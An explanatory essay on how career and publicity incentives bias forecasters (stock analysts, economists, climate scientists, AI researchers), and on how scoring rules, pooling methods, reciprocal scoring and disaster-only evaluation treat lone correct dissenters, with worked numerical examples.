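A junior analyst can lose her job over an extreme forecast, while a consultant who owns her firm may gain free publicity from one. The best evidence comes from stock analysts and economists, because decades of their forecasts are on record along with their employers' names. The evidence for climate scientists and AI researchers is mostly testimony, and nobody seems to have measured the penalty in AI.

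### Why it is safer to be wrong together

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explain why managers who care about their reputations may copy each other and ignore their own information. Their argument is about investment, but it also applies to forecasts. They assume that some people are able and have real information, and that these people tend to see the same thing because they are looking at the same truth. Everyone else sees only noise, and nobody knows in advance who is able.

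Some made-up numbers show what follows. Suppose half of all forecasters are able, and all the able ones see the same signal about whether a recession is coming, which is right 80% of the time. The others might as well toss coins. Before anyone speaks, a recession is as likely as not. Anna forecasts first and Beth second. If the audience believes that both report honestly, it will afterwards give Beth these chances of being able:

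| | Anna was right | Anna was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Beth was right | 65% | 53% |
| Beth was wrong | 13% | 46% |

Being wrong alone is much worse for Beth than being wrong with Anna, because two able forecasters would have made the same mistake. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame.

Now suppose Anna forecasts a recession and Beth's signal points the other way. The two signals cancel out, so Beth thinks a recession is 50% likely. If she reports her own signal, she can expect a reputation of 33%, the average of 53% and 13%. If she copies Anna, she can expect about 56%, so she copies Anna. If the audience realizes that she would do this whatever her own signal was, it will learn nothing from her agreement and her reputation will stay at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

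Every forecaster after Beth is in the same position. If there are ten forecasters, the public hears ten matching forecasts that contain only Anna's information.

In a comment under the same title, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the model's result hardly depends on its assumption that able people see the same signal. Someone who wants to look able will try to be right, and once earlier forecasts have made one outcome more likely, backing that outcome is usually safer.

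### Reputation and contests pull in opposite directions

A forecaster can feel this pull even when there are no other forecasters. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model a forecaster who combines what everyone already expects with private evidence. Suppose people generally expect the economy to grow by 2%, and her evidence points to 6%. If she trusts the two equally, her honest forecast is the midpoint, 4%.

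An audience that expects honesty can work backwards from 4% and conclude that her evidence pointed to 6%. But she expects growth of about 4% herself, and if that happens, evidence of 6% will look poor. She would rather have people think that her evidence pointed to 4%, so she publishes the forecast that would follow from it:

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2% = 3%

Shifting a forecast towards the prior expectation to look well informed stops working once the audience expects it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters then no longer shift their forecasts this way, but the forecasts are less precise than honest ones because the audience can't recover the evidence behind them. The audience therefore gets less information from a forecaster who is trying to look well informed, whether or not it expects the shift.

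A contest with a single winner has the opposite effect. A forecast of 4% is still the most likely to be close, but many rivals will be near it. A forecaster who goes higher has fewer rivals to beat if growth is unusually strong, so she publishes more than 4%. According to *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (2015), exaggerating lowers her chance of winning but makes her more visible if she wins.

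Unusually high forecasts should turn out too low if forecasters shade towards the prior expectation, as one theory holds, and too high if they exaggerate, as the other holds. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies that found strong evidence of the second pattern, and Halperin and Mazlish found it in survey averages from 89 countries. But forecasters who trust their own evidence too much would make the same errors, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone exaggerates on purpose.

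Clustered forecasts aren't proof of herding either. From 1972 to 2004, the forecasts of American growth that *Business Week* collected varied less than growth itself. Honest forecasts would also vary less, because honest forecasters allow for the possibility that their evidence is wrong.

### What happened to analysts

Stock analysts forecast company earnings, so researchers can compare each forecast with other analysts' forecasts and with the actual result. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts behaved as if they knew this, staying closer to the consensus,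 publishing early less often and revising their forecasts more often.

In a master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino (2015) used similar methods on data from 1983 to 2013, ranking analysts by how far their forecasts had been from their colleagues' over three years. Before 2003, the tenth furthest from their colleagues were 4.7 percentage points more likely than the rest to stop publishing forecasts the following year, after controlling for accuracy. On average, 10.6% of analysts stopped each year. The least accurate tenth were 3 points more likely to stop, so differing from colleagues seems to have raised an analyst's chance of stopping at least as much as being inaccurate did.

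From 2003 on, both penalties disappeared, and bold analysts became slightly more likely to move to a large firm. American regulators had just introduced rules against conflicts of interest in stock research, which may have changed how firms judged their analysts, but Marcelino accepts there could be other causes. Marcelino also counts everyone who dropped out of the database as having lost a job, although some may have left for a better one.

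Hong and Kubik (2003) avoided that problem in *Analyzing the Analysts* by following analysts' moves between more and less prestigious firms. Their database covered 12,336 analysts from 1983 to 2000. Very inaccurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move down, and very accurate ones were about 52% more likely to move up. But with accuracy held constant, analysts who were often more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up. Optimism helps a brokerage sell shares and win business from the companies it covers. During the late-1990s boom, accuracy mattered less for analysts' careers, and optimism probably mattered more.

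These results suggest that employers didn't punish all departures from the consensus equally. An analyst who was too optimistic about a company's profits departed from the consensus in a direction that made her employer money.

Clement and Tse (2005) found in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* that bold forecasts were more accurate, which makes the penalty harder to defend. They also found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a larger brokerage or followed fewer industries.

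Their definition of "bold" was mild, and it included forecasts far less extreme than predicting that a company will go bankrupt. Suppose an analyst's last forecast was $1.00 a share and the consensus is now $1.05. If she moves to $1.06, her forecast counts as bold because it is above both numbers. If she moves to $1.03, it counts as herding because it is between them.

The penalty may also help explain why the bold forecasts were good. If analysts risk their jobs by making bold forecasts, those with weak evidence will mostly avoid making them, and the bold forecasts that remain will come from people with good reasons. Removing the penalty would lead analysts to reveal more private information, but it would also add noise to their forecasts.

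### What economists gain by standing out

Firms often employ economists to forecast growth and inflation partly for the publicity. *Business Week* used to print a profile and photograph of the economist whose forecast had come closest the year before. When Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the board of the US central bank in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice made the best forecast in a well-known survey. Reporters rarely wrote about the least accurate forecaster, partly because firms would then have stopped taking part in the surveys.

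Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that this can create disagreement among people who believe exactly the same thing. Suppose 50 economists agree that there is a 40% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of zero growth, with the rest spread over other values. They care only about publicity, which goes to whoever names the right number and which several winners have to share. If all 50 say 2%, each can expect very little, and anyone who switches to zero would have that prize to herself. They will keep switching until 20 of them say 2% and five say zero:

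0.40 / 20 = 0.10 / 5 = 0.02

Each economist can now expect 2% of the prize whichever number she names, so nobody gains by changing her forecast. The public sees five economists predicting stagnation, though none of them thinks it likely. If employers also pay for accuracy, the forecasts move back towards the middle, and if they pay only for accuracy, everyone gives the same number.

These exaggerations roughly cancel out in the average, because when too many economists forecast a boom, some will do better by forecasting a slump. Copying doesn't cancel out, because forecasters who copy others don't report their own information, so the average leaves it out.

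Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995. Banks and industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period, and the typical error of the consensus was 22% smaller than the average firm's. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none did so in both.

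In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont asked whether economists become bolder with age. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes the data, which covered 118 economists in *Business Week*'s survey from 1971 to 1992. With each decade of experience, their growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus. This shift is noticeable when growth is often only 2% or 3%, and it made the forecasts less accurate. Most of the shift came from 11 people who had founded consulting firms named after themselves, while economists who stayed with one employer changed little.

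The effect of age has not held up well. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) found contradictory results in another survey and suggested that a difference in survey method could explain both. One obvious difference is that forecasters in this survey are anonymous, so they can't win publicity. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) found no effect of age in the *Wall Street Journal* survey either, and the *Journal* prints its forecasters' names. It did find that independent forecasters were more extreme than those at financial firms, so owning the business seems to matter more than age.

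Publicity may be especially important for forecasts about the distant future, which nobody can check soon. *Long-Horizon Forecasts* (2024) found that stock analysts were more likely to publish such forecasts if trading fees made up more of their firms' revenue, and concluded that the firms were giving up some accuracy for publicity.

The table sets out which incentives should produce which behaviour.

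| What the forecaster depends on | Likely effect on her forecasts | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for accuracy alone | Honest, and close to the consensus if everyone has similar information | Economists at banks and industrial companies |
| People who judge her ability and can end her career | Closer to the consensus, or vaguer | Inexperienced stock analysts |
| Publicity for the closest forecast | Exaggerated | Independent economists |
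| An employer that profits from good news | Optimistic | Analysts at brokerages, especially in the late 1990s |

### Reticence among climate scientists

Scientists' colleagues decide who gets published and funded, which should make scientists cautious. The climate scientist James Hansen argued in *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* (2007) that such caution had affected what scientists said about ice sheets. A lawyer for car manufacturers had asked him to name a glaciologist who shared his view that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. He couldn't name one on the spot, although several had told him privately how worried they were. He also recalled that the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his research after he published a paper on global warming in 1981.

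Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues looked for the same tendency in published predictions. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), they argue that scientists had underestimated several changes, including sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice. They attribute this to scientific values. Because researchers are expected to be restrained and unemotional, they distrust dramatic results and hold them to a higher standard of proof than reassuring ones.

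One objection is that these cases may not be typical. In the same year as Hansen's paper, the UN's climate panel warned that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a badly exaggerated claim that it later withdrew. Forecasts of global temperature have also been fairly good. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 of them and found that ten matched the observed warming. The number rose to 14 after they adjusted for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

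Scientists can also underestimate a change because they don't understand it. In 2007 the UN panel projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the 2090s, and said that this left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets. No model at the time could simulate that acceleration reliably, so a bolder panel could only have guessed at it.

Hansen's own numbers show why colleagues hesitated. To illustrate how fast a non-linear process could go, he supposed that ice sheets added 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount doubled every decade, which would bring the total to about 5 metres by 2095. In 2008, the glaciologist Tad Pfeffer and colleagues calculated that glaciers would have to move implausibly fast to produce even 2 metres by 2100. In its 2021 report, the UN panel gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for very high emissions, but could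 not rule out about 2 metres. Hansen's warning of more than a metre is now close to the mainstream, but 5 metres is still far outside it.

Neither paper measured how a bold forecast affects a scientist's career. Hansen describes his own experience, and he went on to run a NASA research institute until 2013. Brysse and colleagues infer social pressure from the direction of the errors, which could have other causes.

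### Testimony from AI

AI researchers had a particular reason to be careful, because unmet promises had already damaged their field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had fallen far short of its early claims, and most British universities lost their AI funding. Another slump followed in the late 1980s. The journalist John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" so that people wouldn't take them for dreamers.

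Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that anyone who talked about human-level AI in the early 2000s was on the "lunatic fringe". He remembered a lot of eye-rolling at conferences even after the company started. Sam Altman told Lex Fridman in a 2023 podcast interview that when OpenAI launched in 2015, people thought the founders were insane. He also said that an eminent scientist at a large AI laboratory had privately told reporters that the team wasn't very good.

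These stories are probably true, but the ridicule did not stop either company from raising money. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion at its launch, and Google paid a reported $400 million or more for DeepMind in 2014. We also hear the stories because the companies succeeded. A graduate student who forecast human-level AI in 2005 and then failed to find a job would be much better evidence of a penalty, but we are unlikely to hear about her.

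Fewer people have testified to keeping quiet. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to his shares. Both cases show that employers can make it harder to criticise a company or draw attention to risks, but neither involved a penalty for naming an early date.

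Fear of ridicule also can't explain most of the errors in AI forecasts. The surveys of AI researchers did not publish answers under respondents' names, so respondents could give an early date without embarrassment. Their median date for a Millennium-type problem was still decades too late. Most seem to have really believed progress would be slow. Social pressure might have shaped that belief by making fast progress seem like a topic for cranks, but this is much harder to test than whether people hide their views.

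Measuring the penalty would require a study like the one Hong and colleagues did of analysts, comparing the later careers of AI researchers who have similar publications but made different forecasts. Until someone does this, we have only anecdotes about the size of the penalty and the reward.

Some of the rewards are large. After publishing his 2024 essay on human-level AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on its ideas. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund was managing more than $1.5 billion. Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* made him famous well outside the field, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Mistakes seem to do established people little harm. Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was badly wrong, but he has since won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, both for his research. Lamont made a similar point about economists to *The University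 of Chicago Magazine*. He thinks their reputations last longer than their track records.

Company leaders gain most directly, because a forecast that AI will soon do most office work also gives people a reason to buy shares in the company that makes it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that even warnings of catastrophe advertise the product by making it sound powerful. Their charge is plausible, because brokerages rewarded stock analysts for optimism that helped sell stocks.

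But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show how far a forecast is from the truth, and Todd's review found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. People with nothing to sell, including some who had left the companies on bad terms, gave similar dates, which a sales motive can't explain. A listener who knows about the motive should shift a chief executive's date somewhat later, but has no reason to ignore the forecast.

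## Do scoring rules and averaging penalise a correct outlier?

Proper scoring rules favour a correct outlier on average, but on rare events her advantage is so small that luck can hide it for hundreds of questions. Averaging penalises her more, because most ways of pooling forecasts shrink or discard a lone dissenter's view whether or not she has information the others lack. Paying people to predict each other's forecasts distorts forecasts more directly, because it gives a dissenter a reason to hide her view. So does judging people only on disasters that happened, which favours those who always predict disaster.

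### Scoring rare events

On the Olympiad question, the domain experts' forecast of 8.6% had a Brier score 0.12 better than the superforecasters' 2.3%. If there had been no medal, it would have scored only 0.007 worse. Over many questions with these same two forecasts, the experts would score better on average if more than about 5.5% of the events happened, which is halfway between the forecasts.

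The reward for accuracy is much smaller when both forecasts are close to zero. Suppose an event has a true chance of 3% and someone forecasts 1%. Her expected loss from the error is:

Brier: (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004

Log: 0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.99) ≈ 0.013

Forecasting a 1% chance of a disaster when the true chance is 3% adds the same expected penalty to the Brier score as forecasting 52% for a fair coin. But the disaster forecast is a much worse mistake, because someone who relies on it will prepare for a third as many disasters as will happen. The log score reflects this better, as its expected penalty is about 16 times as large for the disaster forecast as for the coin forecast.

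Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of such events a 3% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and 3% is correct. The table shows how often the first forecaster gets the better score.

| Independent questions | Ahead on Brier score | Ahead on log score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 46% |
| 100 | 58% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 99% |

With 20 questions, there is a 54% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 1% wins on both scores. With 100 questions, the two forecasters tie on the Brier score 23% of the time.

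Nobody has 1,000 independent questions about rare events in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has so far scored only 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, across all subjects, some of them closely related. A tournament this small can't reliably reward someone for saying 3% instead of 1%.

The log score can reveal larger errors. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance gets a log score of 9.2, while one who said 3% gets 3.5. Their Brier scores hardly differ, at 1.00 and 0.94. An organiser who cares about the difference between "unlikely" and "practically impossible" should therefore prefer the log score.

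### Pooling five forecasts

Suppose five people give an event 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 60%. The pooled forecast depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 2% |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5% |
| Mean | 14% |
| Geometric mean of odds, squared | 0.3% |

To take the geometric mean of odds, multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

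(1/99 × 2/98 × 2/98 × 5/95 × 60/40)^(1/5) ≈ 0.051

Odds of 0.051 are a probability of about 5%. Squaring them, which is a form of extremizing, gives odds of 0.0026, or a probability of about 0.3%. This pooled forecast is lower than any of the forecasts from the four people who thought the event unlikely, and it shows little trace of the dissenter's 60%.

If the dissenter says 99% instead of 60%, the median and the trimmed mean stay the same, while the mean rises to 22% and the geometric mean of odds to about 10%. If she says 100%, her odds are infinite and she alone determines the geometric mean. Users of this method therefore usually move forecasts of 0% and 100% slightly towards 50% before averaging.

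*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is correct if each forecast describes a different possible case, only one case applies, and nobody knows which. In the example, one of the five people would understand the situation, and each would be equally likely to be that person. The geometric mean of odds is correct if everyone is repeating the same evidence. Multiplying the odds is correct if people start from even odds and have separate evidence.

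For two forecasts of 30% and 80%, these three rules give 55%, 57% and 63%. All three results are above 50%, so a test that only counts correct yes-or-no predictions scores the rules the same. The same happens with the five forecasts above, where every method gives a "no".

### Extremizing, and away from what?

The argument for extremizing is that an average understates what a group knows when its members know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown and equally likely to take any value. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each gives a two-thirds chance that tomorrow's flip will be heads. The right pooled answer is two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but three-quarters if they saw different flips, because the group has then seen two heads. Any average of the two forecasts gives two-thirds in both cases. Extremizing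 by squaring the odds gives 80%, which is slightly too high even when the flips were different.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add that random errors push the mean towards 50%, because a forecast near zero has more room to move up than down. Suppose the right probability is 2%, and one person's odds are four times too low while another's are four times too high. Their forecasts are 0.5% and 7.5%, and the mean is 4%. The geometric mean of the odds still gives 2%, so it doesn't need correcting for this effect, and neither does the median.

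Squaring the odds moves a forecast away from 50%. That makes sense if people would say 50% without any evidence, but for a rare event they would start from a low base rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues that a pooled forecast should take this starting probability into account. It also finds that the more information forecasters share, the less extremizing the pooled forecast needs, and that sometimes it should be made less extreme.

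In the example of five, this can reverse the direction of the adjustment. Suppose everyone started from a base rate of 1%, or odds of 1:99. The geometric mean of their odds is about 5:99, so on average their evidence raised the odds fivefold. Extremizing away from the base rate by squaring that change gives a 25-fold increase, to 25:99, or 20%. Extremizing the same forecasts away from 50% gives 0.3%.

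If the five forecasters' evidence were completely separate, the right answer would be higher still. The dissenter's 60% means that her evidence raised the odds about 150-fold, while the others' evidence left them unchanged or raised them two to five times. Multiplying all five changes gives 97%. In that case the others' lower forecasts don't contradict hers, because they haven't seen her evidence. This is an extreme assumption, since five people forecasting the same event nearly always share some information, but it shows how far an average can fall below the forecast that the combined evidence supports.

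Extremizing can also make forecasts less well calibrated when forecasters all start from the same biased prior, as Peker and Wilkening (2022) warn in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*. The 2022 superforecasters may have shared such a prior about AI. They gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance. Squaring the odds would have lowered that to 0.06% and raised their log score from 3.77 to 7.5.

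### Which pool is most accurate?

Extremizing still does well on average. In *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, Satopää and colleagues (2015) use a model of partly shared information to show that moving a pooled forecast slightly towards the extremes is more likely to improve it than to harm it.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of pooling forecasts on 462 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that ran from 2011 to 2015. About 500 people answered each question, and about 20% of the events happened.

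| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.098 |
| Trimmed mean, using only the middle fifth of forecasts | 0.084 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.063 |
| Extremized mean | 0.061 |
| Mean of the five people with the best past scores | 0.054 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | 0.046 |

The winning method adjusts the pool according to how lopsided the forecasts are, beyond what their mean and spread would lead one to expect. A small group whose forecasts are far from everyone else's gives the distribution a longer tail on that side. Past questions determine the size and direction of the adjustment. If minorities had usually been wrong on those questions, the method would have moved the pool away from them. But minorities turned out to be well informed on average, both on these questions and on 500 general-knowledge statements.

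The adjustment put the pooled forecast on the right side of 50% for 95% of the geopolitical questions, up from 91% for the ordinary extremized mean. The two methods differed most on questions such as whether Viktor Yanukovych would leave office as president of Ukraine by May 2014. Powell and colleagues suggest that the evidence on such questions may be "lumpy", meaning that a few people have found a decisive fact that most have missed.

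This is good evidence against automatically discarding outliers, but it is about minorities in large crowds. In a group of 500, a 5% minority is 25 people. Powell and colleagues recommend at least 30 forecasts per question and 30 past questions, so their method can't help with one dissenter on a panel of five. They also acknowledge that something other than informed minorities may explain the pattern.

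More recent comparisons, most of which use AI forecasts, find smaller differences between the simple methods. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten AI forecasts per question and got Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean with 30 forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments.

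The weight each forecaster gets may matter more than the type of average. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, paired AI models that were individually weaker than the best model in their group. A simple mean of the two matched or beat the best model for 6% of the 1,121 pairs, and the geometric mean of odds did so for 5%. A weighted sum, with weights learned from other questions, did so for 28%. But learning such weights takes hundreds of scored questions, and a forecaster whose main contribution is a rare warning won't have that many.

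### Why average accuracy doesn't settle it

A method can be the most accurate over hundreds of questions and still fail whenever a lone dissenter is right. Suppose 100 questions all produce the same five forecasts as before. In 95 of them the dissenter is mistaken and the true chance is 2%. In the other five she knows something and the true chance is 60%. The average chance across all the questions is:

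0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%

If the person pooling the forecasts can't tell the two kinds of question apart, her best forecast is 4.9%, which is close to the geometric mean of odds. Compared with the median of 2%, it improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0008, a difference researchers would probably miss in a study of a few hundred questions. It is still far too low for the five questions where the dissenter is right.

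If the person pooling the forecasts could find out which kind of question she faced, the expected score would improve by a further 0.016, about 19 times as much. In this example, asking the dissenter for reasons would improve the score far more than finding a better average. *AIA Forecaster* offers some support for this. The system's mean, median and trimmed mean were almost equally accurate, but its forecasts improved substantially when a supervising AI model examined disagreements between the individual forecasts and tried to resolve them.

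### Paying people to predict each other

Scoring needs an outcome, and some questions won't have one for decades, or ever. Nobody can observe how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy that no government adopted. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful forecasts on such questions. An organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closer the prediction, the more the person is rewarded. If everyone expects the others to work hard and be honest, the best strategy is to work out the right answer, because the others will be trying to do the same.

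They tested this on 1,284 online volunteers, who forecast ten outcomes less than a month ahead, such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the first two groups scored −0.53 and −0.52, while the control group scored −0.34.

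The experiment provides little evidence about extreme forecasts, because few people have private insight into next month's weather and the main measure used only each person's median. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered the 5th to the 95th percentile. But that measure was the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, which penalises wide ranges even when they are justified, so it can't show whether reciprocal scoring makes people's estimates of the tails worse.

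Now consider a dissenter who thinks an event has a 30% chance and expects the other group's median to be 3%. If she cares only about the prize, she should write 3%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters also care about the truth, so they report a weighted average of their own belief and what they expect others to say. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she reports:

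0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 3% = 5.7%

The organiser would see a forecast close to the consensus and have no way of knowing that she believed 30%.

Karger and colleagues recognise the problem, giving the example of a forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know and would score best by ignoring it. Their remedy is large teams that share information freely. If the other team has 50 people, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

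But the person who finds the article can't move the median alone. She has to convince about half of her team, or at least enough people near the middle. The remedy also doesn't help when people interpret the same facts differently. People who forecast rapid AI progress mostly relied on published benchmark scores and spending figures, which their critics could see too.

The method is most attractive for the questions where such disagreements are largest. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it for long-range scenarios that are hard to score in the ordinary way. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk described earlier, the concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the organisers had paid the concerned participants to predict the sceptics' median, they would have earned most by writing 0.12%,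 which would have reflected their understanding of the sceptics rather than their own beliefs.

### What LEAP's 23% meant

Confusion between what people believe and what they expect others to say also affected the first results from LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-quality novels, outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

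The survey actually asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) best matched reality. After readers pointed out that the 23% was a predicted share of votes, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

A share of votes can differ a lot from a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. LEAP scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

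0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 10% = 17%

Another expert might be certain that progress won't be rapid but expect 17% of the panel to say that it was, and he would give the same answer despite holding a quite different belief. Some respondents also seem to have misread the question and given their own probability, so nobody can recover what the experts believed from these answers.

The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. The format also penalises dissenters less than reciprocal scoring does, because the panel will vote after seeing what happened. An expert confident of rapid progress can expect her colleagues to notice it by then, so she has less reason to move her answer towards theirs. The error affected one of 18 questions, but that question bore most directly on how fast AI would change the world.

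### Judging forecasters only on disasters

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate how the public tends to examine forecasts only after a disaster, which makes predicting disaster every time the best strategy.

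In a hypothetical 1,000-day period, a careful forecaster gives a 20% chance of a destructive storm on each of 100 dangerous days and a 1% chance on each of the other 900. She is perfectly calibrated, so there are 20 storms on the dangerous days and nine on the others. An alarmist gives a 90% chance every day.

| Average Brier score | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 days | 0.025 | 0.787 |
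| Only the 29 days with storms | 0.746 | 0.010 |

Someone who scores only the stormy days will conclude that the alarmist is nearly perfect and that the careful forecaster is worse than a coin toss. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, but they have misused it by choosing which days to score after seeing the weather.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another added a large constant to each of those forecasts. The second forecaster's average squared error was about ten times as large over all 10,000 cases (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller among the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). The reversal disappears when events are easy to predict, because the first forecaster then predicts the extreme ones too.

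Selecting cases by forecast is safe, unlike selecting them by outcome. The alarmist said 90% every day, but storms came on only 2.9% of days. When the careful forecaster said 20%, storms came 20% of the time. Anyone with the full record can make this comparison and see which forecaster to trust.

Simply giving more weight to disasters brings the problem back. Suppose an organiser counts a score ten times if the event happens and once if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 3% then gets her best expected score by reporting:

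(10 × 0.03) / (10 × 0.03 + 0.97) ≈ 24%

Some scoring rules emphasise the tail without rewarding this kind of exaggeration, and in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues they ranked the honest forecaster first again.

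## How can forecasting institutions give tails their due without rewarding contrarians?

Forecasting institutions can ask for probabilities at several levels of severity, score every answer by a rule fixed in advance, and publish dissenters' reasons. These steps penalize habitual exaggeration. But even with them, a few dozen results are too few to identify a good forecaster of very rare events, and some of the steps give contrarians new opportunities. Decision-makers can avoid part of the problem, because a cheap precaution may be worth taking even if the disaster is unlikely.

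### Scores that emphasise the tail

Suppose a city asks forecasters how high its river will rise next year. A full answer gives the chance that the river stays below 5 metres, below 6 metres, and so on for every height. Statisticians often score such answers with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores at all heights. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed weighting it:

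∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast chance that the river peaks at or below height z, and y is the actual peak. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the peak was at or below z and 0 if it was higher. The organiser chooses the weight w(z). A city that cares only about floods above 7 metres can set w(z) to 1 from 7 metres upwards and 0 below.

The weight depends on the height z, not on how high the river rose, so forecasters' flood probabilities affect their scores in dry years too. This avoids the mistake of judging forecasters only on disasters that happened. In the made-up example below, the river reaches 7.5 metres in one year out of ten and stays under 7 metres in the others. For simplicity, the score adds the Brier scores at 7 and 8 metres only, and lower is better.

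| Forecaster | Chance above 7 m | Chance above 8 m | Flood year | Other years | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 2% | 0.5% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 0.096 |
| Informed dissenter | 10% | 2% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Contrarian | 90% | 80% | 0.650 | 1.450 | 1.370 |

The contrarian does best in the flood year but far worse than the others over the decade. The dissenter beats the consensus only narrowly over the decade, and would have lost to it if there had been no flood.

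Lerch and colleagues found much the same in their simulation. Under a threshold-weighted score, where lower is better, the forecaster who exaggerated every forecast averaged 0.575, and the one who made the best use of the available information averaged 0.018. A third forecaster, who ignored that information and gave the same long-run distribution every time, averaged 0.019. The weighted score therefore penalized exaggeration but barely separated the second and third forecasters. The unweighted score separated them more clearly, at 0.46 and 0.57.

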